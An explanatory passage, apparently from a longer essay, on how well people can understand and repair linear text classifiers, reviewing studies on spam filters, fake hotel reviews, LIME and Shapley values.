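A coin toss would match 50% of the model's classifications. Someone who ignored the model and judged the reviews with 60% accuracy would agree with it about 58% of the time, if their errors were unrelated to the model's (0.6 × 0.878 + 0.4 × 0.122 = 0.576). By that standard, spending an hour and a half with a linear model did not help people predict its classifications.

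This result is weaker evidence about visible weights than it seems, because people saw the highlights only after guessing, and saw shades of colour instead of numbers. In the apartment experiments, the coefficients stayed on the screen while people guessed. The study therefore measured how much people could remember and apply to a new review, since they had no way to add up the score. Earlier, Hase and Bansal (2020) also found no clear benefit from any of five kinds of explanation for text classifiers, and their participants reported trouble retaining what they had learned. Arora and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by giving one test review after every two training reviews.

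Arora and colleagues also question whether simulatability is the right measure. A person may learn that "my family" pushes a review towards "fake" without knowing how that weighs against 100 other words. That knowledge helps little in predicting a verdict, but it is enough for choosing what to edit. The results give this idea some support. While the highlights were visible, people reversed more than four times as many verdicts as the control group did. Most of that advantage disappeared on the test reviews. They report the remaining gain of about three points in confidence as statistically significant, but their 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

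The result was clearer with a larger model, the neural network BERT. The researchers trained a linear model to imitate it and gave participants the 20 words with the largest weights for each class, along with highlights. On the test reviews, these participants reversed 31.6% of BERT's verdicts, compared with 12.4% in the control group. They were no better than the control group at predicting the verdicts, even though they could see which words tended to push BERT toward each class.

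### Repairing a classifier with ten words

A user who finds a friend's email in the spam folder may want to correct the filter as well as predict what it will do. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) describe a program they built that let people correct a classifier by editing its list of words. The program used naive Bayes to sort messages from two newsgroups, one on hockey and one on baseball.

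The program began with five labelled messages per topic and used only the ten words that best separated them. For each message, it displayed the words that had counted, in sizes that showed their influence, and a chart of how the size of each folder affected the verdict. Users could add words, remove them, drag a bar to make a word more or less important, and undo any change. They could also label more messages. The verdicts updated at once. (In a jointly fitted filter, changing one word and retraining would have moved the other words' weights as well.)

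Of the 77 participants, 40 used this version for 30 minutes. The other 37 could only label messages and saw no explanations. Kulesza and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. F1 combines the share of messages the classifier assigns to a topic correctly, out of all those it assigns there, with the share of the topic's messages that it finds.

| | Edited words and labelled messages | Only labelled messages |
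|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with a short word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

With short word lists, people who could edit the words produced better classifiers than people who could only label messages, and did so with about a quarter as many labels. They removed seven of the ten original words and added about 34, ending with roughly 36. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the people who could only label, and had labelled 182 messages, had the best classifier in the study. However, it relied on a vocabulary that they had never seen and could not have edited.

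The program's designers chose a short list as a compromise. They wanted complete explanations, but users in their earlier work had struggled to find the features to adjust when there were many. They started with ten words after checking that 50 worked no better on so little training data. A larger vocabulary did help when there were more labelled messages. The highest average F1 was 0.85 with short word lists and 0.94 with every word.

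The 52% gain in understanding also needs qualification, because participants who had used the editing version had a chart of its important words to consult during the test, and the others did not. The test asked why the classifier would assign short messages to one topic or the other. Most of the editing group's advantage came from recognising words with no obvious link to the topic, which the chart would have shown them. They averaged only 1.8 points out of 8 on the effect of folder size, which required understanding how the parts of the sum fit together.

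### Repairing a model with thousands of features

A person can inspect only a small part of a larger model. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) gave 25 people with machine-learning experience a classifier of film reviews with about 6,460 features, each one to three words long. The classifier was a random forest, not a weighted sum. Participants decided whether to keep each of the 56 most informative features, less than 1% of the total. For each feature, they saw examples of it in use and the model's F1 with and without it, measured on 100 reviews set aside for this.

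They removed about half of the 56. After these repairs, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews whose scores they could see. The gain did not carry over to 2,500 reviews they never saw, where average F1 went from 0.774 to 0.763, a change that could be due to chance.

*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) describes one way this happens. Suppose "invoice" occurs by chance in four spam emails and no legitimate ones. The program gives the word a positive weight and shows the user the counts. Because of those counts, the user marks the word as relevant, and the program raises the weight further, so the same four emails are counted twice. Daee and colleagues estimated how much of a user's feedback simply reflected the data they had been shown, and corrected for it. In a study where 48 people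 rated words for a sparse linear model of review sentiment, the correction improved the model's predictions.

Wu and colleagues then simulated users who edited features by fixed rules, in 97,200 runs that included linear models and a collection of spam from the company Enron. On average, the edits did not improve the classifiers, and on the Enron emails they made them slightly worse. Edits tended to help when the classifier had 500 examples and to hurt when it had 5,000. This pattern fits the results of Kulesza and colleagues, whose users started with ten labelled messages and knew far more about hockey than the classifier did. A person's knowledge of words can make up for missing data, but a filter trained on thousands of emails benefits less from it.

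### Switching off hidden features

Neural networks are harder to repair because their last step adds up unnamed features that the network has learned. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) studied small networks whose last step was a weighted sum of 30 such features. For each feature, they drew a cloud of the phrases that activated it most, and ten crowd workers chose the class that the cloud suggested. If the majority disagreed with the class that the network's weights favoured, the researchers switched the feature off and retrained the final sum.

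The method worked well when the training data contained accidental clues. One network had learned to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity partly by the writers' names, such as Keith and Schneider. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers switched off about 14 of its 30 features. F1 on similar posts fell from 0.853 to 0.828, so the change would have looked harmful if they had tested only on those, but F1 on web pages about the same subjects rose from 0.731 to 0.799.

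Attempts to reduce gender bias had mixed results. A network that sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses tended to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. After the workers repaired it, a measure of the gap in false-positive rates between the sexes fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. On a network that detected abusive language, the same procedure made the bias worse. Many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers reasonably judged these features relevant to abuse. One annotator then switched off every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced the bias by most measures but lowered F1 on the original data by 4%.

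The workers could judge whether a feature was relevant to abuse, but they couldn't tell from the cloud how the network would classify harmless sentences about women. The method also becomes laborious as models grow. Having ten workers judge each of 30 clouds takes 300 judgments. The standard version of BERT has 768 features before its final sum, so it would take 7,680.

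## Words that predict well without making sense to readers

Some features keep predicting well on new data although nobody can say why, and even a person who can read every weight in a filter may not know how to interpret them. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, however, assumed that a feature which makes no sense to people is probably a bad one, and they let crowd workers' judgments decide which features to switch off.

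### Long rules and strange rules

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two faults that critics of machine learning often treat as one. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for a person to follow. It is nonintuitive when people can't find a sensible reason for the pattern it relies on, even if the rule itself is plain.

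A filter that blocks every email containing "our" is easy to apply but nonintuitive. A filter that adds up scores for 2,000 words is inscrutable, even if readers would expect every one of those words in an advert. Cutting the second filter to ten words would make it easy to follow, but shortening can't make the first more intuitive because it already uses only one word.

Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that affect how hard a model is to follow. In a linear model, the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. In a monotonic model, raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. In a continuous model, a small change in an input never makes the output jump. The fourth is dimensionality, the number of features.

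An early credit-scoring system gave applicants points for time at their current address, but the points were not a linear, monotonic or continuous function of that time. Applicants got 39 points if they had lived there for less than six months, 30 points for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 points from then until about three and a half years. The score did not return to 39 until seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas use the system as an example of complexity, but this feature alone is easy to apply. A clerk could look up the points in a short table but could not tell an applicant why someone who moved in last month is a better risk than someone who has stayed for two years.

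Of the four sources of difficulty, only the number of features applies to a bag-of-words filter. Its score is linear, and each word always pushes the score in the same direction. A word is either present or absent, so there are no in-between values at which the score could jump, although the verdict does jump at the threshold. Selbst and Barocas write that extra variables are hard to handle because people must keep the interactions between them in mind. But once training has fixed a linear filter's weights, its score contains no interactions, and it is hard to follow only because the sum is long.

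### How people judge a rule they can read

People usually want to see a model's rules to judge whether they are good. Selbst and Barocas argue that a description of the rules isn't enough to make that judgment, and that people use intuition to supply the rest, mostly without noticing.

Caruana and colleagues trained a model to predict complications from pneumonia, and it learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern in the hospital records was real, though it looks wrong to anyone who knows a little about the two diseases. Patients with asthma monitored their breathing and came to hospital sooner, and doctors gave them faster and closer attention. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have withdrawn the attention that had kept these patients alive.

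If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, doctors could neither have explained the pattern nor dismissed it as obviously wrong. Selbst and Barocas observe that people then fall back on a default. Engineers who inspect models this way tend to remove what is clearly wrong and leave the rest, while some legal scholars prefer to keep only what clearly makes sense. One of them, Pauline Kim, discusses a finding that employees who installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Kim would make it illegal to use such a pattern if doing so disadvantaged a protected group and no one could sensibly explain the pattern.

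Both defaults depend on whether a story comes to mind, which is a poor test. A well-known image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been pictured in the snow. They concluded that the story would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies. Restricting models to causes would not help much either, since the causes of human behaviour can be as odd as any correlation.

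Intuition is still useful for noticing possible errors. In the asthma case, it led the researchers to question what the model had learned, and knowledge of how the hospital treated its patients then explained the pattern. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence that people's intuitions about which features matter can help them detect a model's errors. Intuition is less informative when people have no expectations about a feature, as with many words in a dictionary of 1,899.

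### "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review

The best-studied example of a puzzling word comes from hotel reviews. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues collected 400 genuine and 400 fake positive reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels. In 2013 Ott and two of those colleagues added 400 negative reviews of each kind, for a total of 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews.

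Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the positive fakes for a dollar each. Each worker saw a hotel's name and website, and had to imagine working in its marketing department and write a realistic review as if they were a customer. The genuine reviews were five-star reviews from TripAdvisor. Ott and colleagues left out first-time reviewers, to reduce the risk of including fakes, and picked reviews about as long as the invented ones.

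People are bad at telling fake reviews from genuine ones. Three students who each judged 160 of the positive reviews were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and only the best of them did significantly better than chance. They were too trusting, and one labelled fewer than 12% of the reviews as fake. People did slightly better on the negative fakes, at 61% compared with 57% for the positive ones, according to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021). Ott and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on single words alone, and it was 88.4% accurate on positive reviews of hotels that were not in its training data.

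In a version of the classifier that also used pairs of words and broad word categories, the word with the most weight as a sign of a fake review was "chicago", followed by words such as "my", "hotel", "luxury", "vacation" and "husband". Signs of a genuine review included "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small". Ott and colleagues explain the signs of genuine reviews by citing research suggesting that liars have trouble inventing spatial details. That explanation makes sense in hindsight, but it is harder to see why "chicago" signals a fake, since every review in the collection is about a Chicago hotel.

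In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) suggest that people who review an imagined hotel stay name the city because they have no particular places to mention. They also tried to teach people the patterns found by a linear support vector machine with one feature per word. This classifier was 86.3% accurate on the full set of reviews.

In the first experiment, 480 people judged 20 reviews each. Most began with a short tutorial of guidelines drawn from research papers, ten example reviews with the important words highlighted, or both. People who took a tutorial were about 60% accurate, which was better than people with no training, but only two of the five tutorials made a statistically significant difference. The tutorial people liked best, which 90% of its users called useful, was not one of those two.

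In the second experiment, another 480 people took that favourite tutorial and then judged reviews with varying amounts of help. Highlighting the ten most important words in a single colour had no reliable effect. Accuracy rose to about 70% when words that pointed to a fake review were red and words that pointed to a genuine one were green. Also showing the classifier's prediction did not significantly improve accuracy further. Of the 320 people who saw red and green words, 26 did better than the classifier on the 20 reviews they judged.

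The rise to 70% doesn't show that people understood the words, because a reader could compare the amounts of red and green highlighting and vote accordingly without knowing why "Chicago" was red. Interviews with 16 graduate students suggest that few understood why words were coloured as they were. All 12 students who had studied example reviews were confused about why certain words counted, and they made up reasons to help themselves remember. One complained that they couldn't "find a rhyme or reason" for the words. Another reasoned that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines. This theory was unlikely to work, at least for the positive reviews, because Ott and colleagues had matched their lengths.

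### Asking language models for the reasons

Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, gave the job of finding reasons to large language models. They first trained a logistic regression on the words in the 1,600 reviews, which reached an F1 of 0.88. The two shares that F1 combines are called precision (how many of the flagged reviews really are fake) and recall (how many of the fakes the classifier flags):

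F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also asked four language models to classify the same reviews with no examples or hints.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy with the nine patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 86.0% | 36.1% | 0.51 | 67.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 76.8% | 48.4% | 0.59 | 69.6% |
| Nova Pro | 55.1% | 68.0% | 19.4% | 0.30 | 59.6% |
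| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 81.0% | 36.3% | 0.50 | 66.0% |

All four unaided models were more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set. Even Nova Pro's 55.1% is about four standard errors above chance on 1,600 reviews. Qu, Guo and Wang describe the models as no better than random guessing because their F1 averaged 0.48. This misreads F1, since calling every review fake takes no skill and would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, higher than any of the four models achieved. Their F1 was low because, like Ott's students, they flagged too few fakes. They were still much worse than a sum of word weights, but they had no training reviews, and far stronger models have appeared since.

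The last column shows how the language models did with help. Qu, Guo and Wang picked 30 words that were among the strongest signs in all ten training runs of their classifier and asked the language models what writing patterns might explain them. The answers amounted to nine patterns. One is that fakes "often use generic category terms and prominent place or brand names", which covers "hotel", "Chicago" and "millennium". When the researchers added all nine patterns to the instructions and had the models classify the reviews again, accuracy rose by two to five percentage points.

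So the nine patterns contain some truth, but we can't tell from this test which ones do, because the models received all nine at once. The 30 words also came from the same reviews used to test the models. A comparison using Haiku is more informative. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no patterns, 59.9% with patterns it proposed without a list of words, from its general knowledge of deception, and 62.7% with patterns it proposed after reading 60 sample reviews. A language model can evidently produce an expert-sounding account of deception that makes its own judgments worse, and Haiku needed the classifier's puzzling words to do better.

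Qu, Guo and Wang also tested whether the patterns hold in other cities. They turned each pattern into a feature by computing how probable a review's exact words would be if a language model were writing a review with that pattern. They then trained logistic regressions on the Chicago reviews and applied them to 240 genuine and 240 fake reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles.

| Features | Accuracy | Fakes caught, of 240 | Genuine reviews flagged, of 240 | F1 |
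|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 74.0% | 143 | 28 | 0.70 |
| Nine patterns | 71.7% | 206 | 102 | 0.75 |
| Both | 77.9% | 160 | 26 | 0.75 |

They conclude that the patterns transfer better than the words. The patterns do have a higher F1, but the classifier that used only patterns got 11 fewer reviews right than the one that used only words. It caught more fakes mainly because it flagged many more reviews, both genuine and fake. The classifier that used both sets of features is better evidence, since it got 19 more reviews right than the one that used only words. Even this gain may not come from the patterns as described. Every additional word makes a review less probable, so all nine features also measure length.

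### Why a word can look senseless

A word that predicts well but makes no sense to readers may have gained its weight from an accident of the dataset. Or it may reflect a real pattern, either one that readers would recognise if someone pointed it out or one that people can't perceive even when they know where to look.

A word can predict well by accident in two ways, and the usual test on held-back data catches only one. If a word happens to occur only in the training spam, the test will expose it. But if the pattern comes from how the data was collected, the held-back data will contain it too, and only data from another source can reveal it. The weight of "our" in the course filter probably reflects how the mail was collected, because much of the legitimate mail came from programmers' discussion lists.

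Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, give examples of words that stand in for something else and look like mistakes out of context. They trained classifiers on 200,000 Amazon reviews per product category, so the most predictive words are unlikely to be flukes. "Problems" predicted a good review because satisfied buyers write "no more problems". In reviews of car parts, "fit" predicted a bad review because buyers expect a part to fit and mention it mostly when it doesn't.

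The word "Chicago" helps classifiers detect fake hotel reviews, but this may be partly because of how the fakes were collected. The pattern is not a fluke, since the classifiers worked on hotels they had not seen. When Qu, Guo and Wang trained a classifier on reviews from three other cities, city names were again among the strongest signs of a fake, but crowd workers had written those fakes too. Ott's workers had a hotel's name and website in front of them as they wrote, and the name may have included the city. One of their fakes mentions "the James Chicago Hotel" and "the James Chicago", while a genuine review of the same hotel calls it "The James". People who write fakes for a living, perhaps without looking at the website, might not repeat the city's name so often. Testing the classifier on fakes caught in real use would help to show whether they do, which testing it on another city with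 the same kind of paid writers can't.

The idea that a useful pattern might be invisible to people became prominent through research on images. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues made such changes to many images and relabelled each one with the class that the classifier now assigned to it. To a person, the pictures in this new training set looked wrongly labelled. Yet a new classifier trained on them recognised unaltered images well above chance, so the invisible changes must have carried information that is also present in real pictures of cats.

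Later work narrowed the claim. Nakkiran showed in the same year that one can also construct changes that fool a classifier without carrying such information, so some of these errors are plain faults. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the invisible patterns were of little use to models trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image. This suggests the patterns are partly specific to one way of training and less a property of cats than the first experiment implied.

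Unlike these changes, words are visible to every reader, but readers can't see a difference in how often a word occurs. Suppose a word occurs in 30% of fake reviews and 20% of genuine ones. Naive Bayes would give it a weight of 0.54, more than any word in Burrell's filter. A person who read ten reviews of each kind would find the word in more of the fakes than the genuine ones only about 60% of the time, and would have hundreds of other words to count. Nobody can pick up such a pattern by reading, even if it has a simple cause. Telling the reader about the pattern can still help, but it helps little when the pattern is in pixels and has no name.

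### Whether a good story explains the filter

It is easy to invent explanations for puzzling words, and they can fit almost any result. Earlier research had found that liars say "I" less often, and psychologists explained that liars distance themselves from the lie. In the fake hotel reviews "I" was more frequent, and Ott and colleagues speculate that the writers wanted to stress that they had been there. The nine patterns from the language models are just as flexible. "Bathroom" and "floor" are signs of a genuine review, supposedly because real guests mention specific features of the room. "Towels" is a sign of a fake, supposedly because fakes list amenities without detail. If the two lists had been swapped, the same explanations would have worked with little editing.

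People also invent explanations when there is nothing to explain. Qu, Arguello and Wang cite an experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews and presented them as signs of the reviewer's opinion. Participants made up reasons why those words mattered.

Their own experiment shows that people can give a believable explanation for a wrong answer. Three hundred people judged whether puzzling words such as "problems" counted towards a positive or a negative verdict. Those relying only on intuition were right half the time, which is unsurprising because the researchers had picked words that would mislead or baffle people. One group saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. They got significantly more answers right, which required little more than reading the chart, but they did not rate the system as more understandable or trustworthy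 than the group without help did. Another group saw 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contained the word. They were better at listing believable situations in which someone would use the word in the positive or negative sense they had chosen, but not significantly better at choosing the right sense. People did best when they saw the proportions along with examples or typical phrases.

Plausible explanations of why words predict can still be useful. Qu, Guo and Wang report an earlier study of 220 people, in which those who had learned the patterns behind the words were better at spotting fake reviews without help than those who had seen only the words. They then interviewed eight people who had judged reviews with highlighted words, first without the patterns and then with them. The words alone confused all eight. Seven accepted some of the patterns and rejected others, depending on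 whether the patterns agreed with their own ideas about fakes. Qu, Guo and Wang take this as a sign of healthy, selective trust. But people who believe whatever fits their existing views would respond the same way, and the interviews don't show which interpretation is right.

An explanation that helps people spot fake reviews may still describe the classifier poorly. Suppose a fake reviewer changes "back to Chicago" to "back to the city". If Lai and colleagues are right that naming the city is a substitute for detail, the new version is just as vague, and a person who had learned this would be just as suspicious. But the classifier drops the whole contribution of "Chicago", because the word is gone. A genuine review that complains about Chicago traffic gets the full contribution, however detailed it is. Anyone who used this explanation to predict the classifier's verdicts would be wrong in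 both cases.

The two published explanations for "Chicago" also differ. Lai and colleagues think the city's name replaces particular places, while Qu, Guo and Wang suggest that fake reviews promote a brand by repeating the hotel's full name. One could compare the explanations by counting how often the word is part of a hotel's name in fake reviews. If it mostly is, removing hotel names before training should take away much of the word's weight. Both explanations could be true, and the weight would be the same whatever the mixture.

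An explanation of one word may also overlook other features that overlap with it. In the classifier that Ott and colleagues examined, the word "hotel" was a sign of a fake review, and the pair "the hotel" was a sign of a genuine one. A review that contains "the hotel" gets both contributions, which partly cancel, so an explanation of why people write "hotel" in fake reviews would cover only one of them.

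### Records of how a filter was built

If people can't tell by intuition whether a strange rule is justified, Selbst and Barocas propose looking at how developers arrived at it. They want developers to record their goals and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how people use its output. For a spam filter, the record would cover where the training mail came from, who labelled it, which features the team tried and rejected, and why it chose the threshold it did. Developers could publish the record, or keep it private until a court or regulator asks for it.

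Selbst and Barocas give the example of a lender whose model uses social media data and turns down a disproportionate number of Black applicants. When asked why such data should bear on credit, the engineer can only reply that "the data says so". The team's records might show that it had tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including the data made the disparity smaller. In that case, a rule that allowed only features with an obvious link to repayment would have made the disparity larger. Selbst and Barocas don't claim that such a record would always justify the model. The model would be harder to judge if the records showed that the team had rejected more sensible features because they cost too much to collect.

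The hotel reviews support the proposal. Ott and colleagues reported that each worker saw the hotel's name and website, which is the best clue that "Chicago" may be a product of the experiment. Inspecting the weights could not have revealed what the workers saw. Similarly, the SpamAssassin corpus notes provide the best clue about "our".

However, records explain decisions, and nobody decided on most of the words in a filter individually. One rule, that a stem must occur at least 100 times, selected all 1,899 features in the course filter, so recording it doesn't explain any particular word's role. A lender's team may discuss whether to use social media data, but no team debates whether to include the word "our". Even perfect records of the process might not explain the weight of "our" unless someone noticed the word and went back to the emails.

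Developers also write the records, and have an interest in appearing careful. A team can document a thorough process that still produces a bad filter, or omit a test that went badly. One advantage of requiring every feature to make sense, as some scholars do, is that an outsider can apply that standard without trusting the developer's account. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich would go further in cases of unequal treatment. If an employer could not explain why a feature predicted job performance, they would presume that the feature was a proxy for membership in a protected group unless the employer proved otherwise. Selbst and Barocas reply that the feature might reflect some other, unidentified trait, and that banning every strange feature would discard useful discoveries.

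Selbst and Barocas concede that some models will remain puzzling even with full records. They expect the number of such cases to shrink considerably, but offer no measurements to support this. Records also help an inspector more than a sender. Someone whose invoice went to the spam folder might learn from the records that the training mail came largely from programmers, but not which words in the invoice counted against it.

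## What short explanations of a verdict leave out

Someone whose invoice went to the spam folder would probably be content with a short answer, such as the few words that counted most against it. Programs that explain classifiers usually give similarly short answers. The bag-of-words filter is good for testing such answers because anyone can compare them with the complete list of contributions.

### Lists of top words

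The simplest explanation ranks an email's words by the size of their contributions and shows the first few. The coverage of such a list is the share of the total absolute contribution that the listed words account for:

coverage = Σ |contribution| over the listed words / Σ |contribution| over all words

In the made-up email with 63 dictionary words, three words contributed +0.4 each and the other sixty contributed −0.03 each. Ignoring signs, the contributions add up to 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0, so the top three words account for 40% of the total.

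| Words listed | Coverage | Sum of the listed contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | +1.20 |
| 10 | 47% | +0.99 |
| 43 | 80% | 0.00 |
| 63 | 100% | −0.60 |

The three words that contributed most to the verdict all point to spam, yet the filter delivered the email. A reader couldn't tell whether the filter had delivered the email or marked it as spam even from the top 43 words, which make up 80% of the contributions.

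A list of words determines the verdict only if those words and the constant put the score further from the threshold than all the other words together could move it back. If the constant and the threshold are zero and the listed words all point the same way, it is enough for them to cover more than 50% of the total absolute contribution. If they point in different directions, even high coverage may not be enough. Suppose two words contribute +2.0 and −1.9, and the absolute contributions of the remaining words total 0.2. The two words cover 95% of the total, but they sum to +0.1, which the remaining words could reverse.

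To correct the impression that the top three words give, the program could print "60 other words: −1.8" below them. The reader would then know that many small contributions outweighed the three large ones, but not which words made the small ones.

A list of words also leaves out how close the verdict was. In Graham's worked example, "madam", "promotion" and "republic" account for 34% of the evidence and correctly point to spam. A reader who saw only those three words would not know that the message cleared the threshold by just 0.03.

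A short list of important words explains less of a verdict as texts get longer, even when a language model both classifies the text and explains the verdict. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify reviews as positive or negative and name the words that mattered most. They blanked out those words, told the model to fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and had it classify the new text. Replacing three words reversed 93% of the verdicts on product reviews, which averaged 11 words. On film reviews, which averaged 213 words, replacing three words reversed only 44% to 46%, and replacing five reversed 68% to 70%.

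Even the 93% is weak evidence that GPT-4o named the right words. The replacements were meant to reverse the sentiment, and the experiment didn't test replacing randomly chosen words for comparison. In an 11-word review, replacing almost any three words that way might be enough to reverse the sentiment.

### Showing every contribution

A linear classifier's verdict can be explained in full. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that adds up weights for words and pairs of adjacent words. A score of zero or more means that a language model probably wrote the text. On paragraphs outside its training data, the detector was 95.0% accurate for the UK Parliament and 97.2% for the Swedish one.

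The display shows the whole text, with each word shaded purple if its weight points to a machine and yellow if it points to a human. Coloured arcs do the same for pairs of words. Suvanto and colleagues stress that the display represents the verdict exactly, whereas most explanation programs give only an approximation.

The worked example is a 42-word sentence about Britain's role in international discussions, which the detector scored at about 13.6. As many as 83 features could contribute to that score, 42 from single words and 41 from pairs of adjacent words. Human authors in the training data tended to write "UK" where the language models wrote "United Kingdom". Replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK" lowered the score to 8.8. Changing six more words, such as "partners" to "allies", lowered it to 2.94, and the detector still attributed the sentence to a machine. A writer who thought "United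 Kingdom" was the reason for the verdict and changed only that would have triggered the detector again.

Even the complete display is hard to use, because it has shades instead of numbers and a reader can't add them up. Replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK" removes two words and three word pairs and adds one word and two pairs, so the 4.8 fall in the score may combine several weights. The display also doesn't show why "constructive" counts as evidence of machine writing. The word also appears in a human-written paragraph about whaling, which the detector classified correctly with a score of −11.8. The detector misclassified about 6% of the human-written UK paragraphs in the test, and their authors would want to know why.

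The team also grouped texts by margin, the distance of the score from zero, and recorded how often the verdict was right in each group. Above a margin of about 6, it was nearly always right. For texts similar to those in the study, knowing the margin would help a reader judge how far to trust a verdict, which no list of words does.

### LIME

LIME, the method that fits a linear model around one input, needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works even when nobody outside the company can see the weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For an email, it works like this:

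1. Make several thousand copies of the email, each with a random selection of its words deleted.
2. Ask the classifier for the spam probability of each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Choose a fixed number of words, say ten, by fitting a weighted sum with an absolute penalty.
5. Fit the probabilities again using only those words. Their weights in this fit are the explanation.

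The toy filter gives "Please send money" a spam probability of 0.65. This falls to 0.57 without "please", 0.45 without "money", and 0.38 without either. LIME would therefore give about +0.20 to "money", +0.07 to "please" and 0 to "send". These values have nearly the same proportions as the filter's own weights of 0.8 and 0.3. But LIME only deletes words, so it can't show that the filter would have delivered the email if "thanks" had been added.

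In the 63-word email, a ten-word explanation would include the three heavy words and seven of the sixty light ones. The light words all matter equally, so the random deletions would determine which seven appear, and a second run might show others. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME adds its own uncertainty in this way. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to random sampling because it gives the most weight to the copies most like the original, but that weighting can't determine which of the sixty equally important words to include.

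Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained models that used at most ten features for any text, generated ten-word explanations with LIME, and found that these recovered more than 90% of those features. Ten words are enough to list every feature such a model uses, so the test doesn't show how well a ten-word list would represent a sum of 63 contributions. Ribeiro and colleagues write that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, nobody can expect a user to understand the prediction, even if the weights are visible.

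"Why Should I Trust You?" also points out that a list of words can't express every kind of behaviour, and that no weighted sum will fit well if the classifier's output changes in a complicated way near the input. The paper suggests measuring how closely the sum matches the classifier's output on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. The fit is usually good for a linear filter, because the logistic function is its only nonlinear part.

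LIME has been most convincing as a way to find faults in training data. In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity with 94.0% accuracy. LIME's explanations included the words "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On 1,638 web pages on the same subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many such words, was less accurate on the posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%).

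Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two classifiers were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world. They saw at most six texts, with six words highlighted in each. In another experiment, workers marked words that the classifier should ignore. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes in total and removed about 200 words, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

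Six words were enough here because a single absurd one shows that something is wrong. But six sensible words would not show that a classifier is sound, because there may be absurd ones further down the list.

### Shapley values

SHAP is based on Shapley values, which were devised to divide a group's winnings among its members. An email's features can be revealed one at a time, in any order, and each one may change the expected score. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

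For most classifiers, measuring how much each word contributed to a verdict takes a great deal of computing. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure for text, in which a program replaces sets of words with a placeholder and compares the outputs. An email with 45 words has about 35 trillion such sets, so programs try only a small sample.

A linear filter needs no sampling. If the features are independent, learning the value of feature j changes the expected score by

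w_j (x_j − mean of x_j)

whatever the program already knows about the other features. Every order gives the same change, so this is the Shapley value. For a yes-or-no word feature, the mean is the share of emails that contain the word.

Absent words therefore count too. Suppose "meeting", which has a weight of −1.5, occurs in 20% of emails. In an email without it, its value is −1.5 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.3. The next table gives the values for "Please send money", using made-up percentages for how many emails contain each of the five words.

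| | Weight | Share of mail with the word | Contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| money | +0.8 | 15% | +0.8 | +0.68 |
| meeting (absent) | −1.5 | 20% | 0 | +0.30 |
| thanks (absent) | −0.7 | 30% | 0 | +0.21 |
| please | +0.3 | 40% | +0.3 | +0.18 |
| free (absent) | +1.2 | 10% | 0 | −0.12 |

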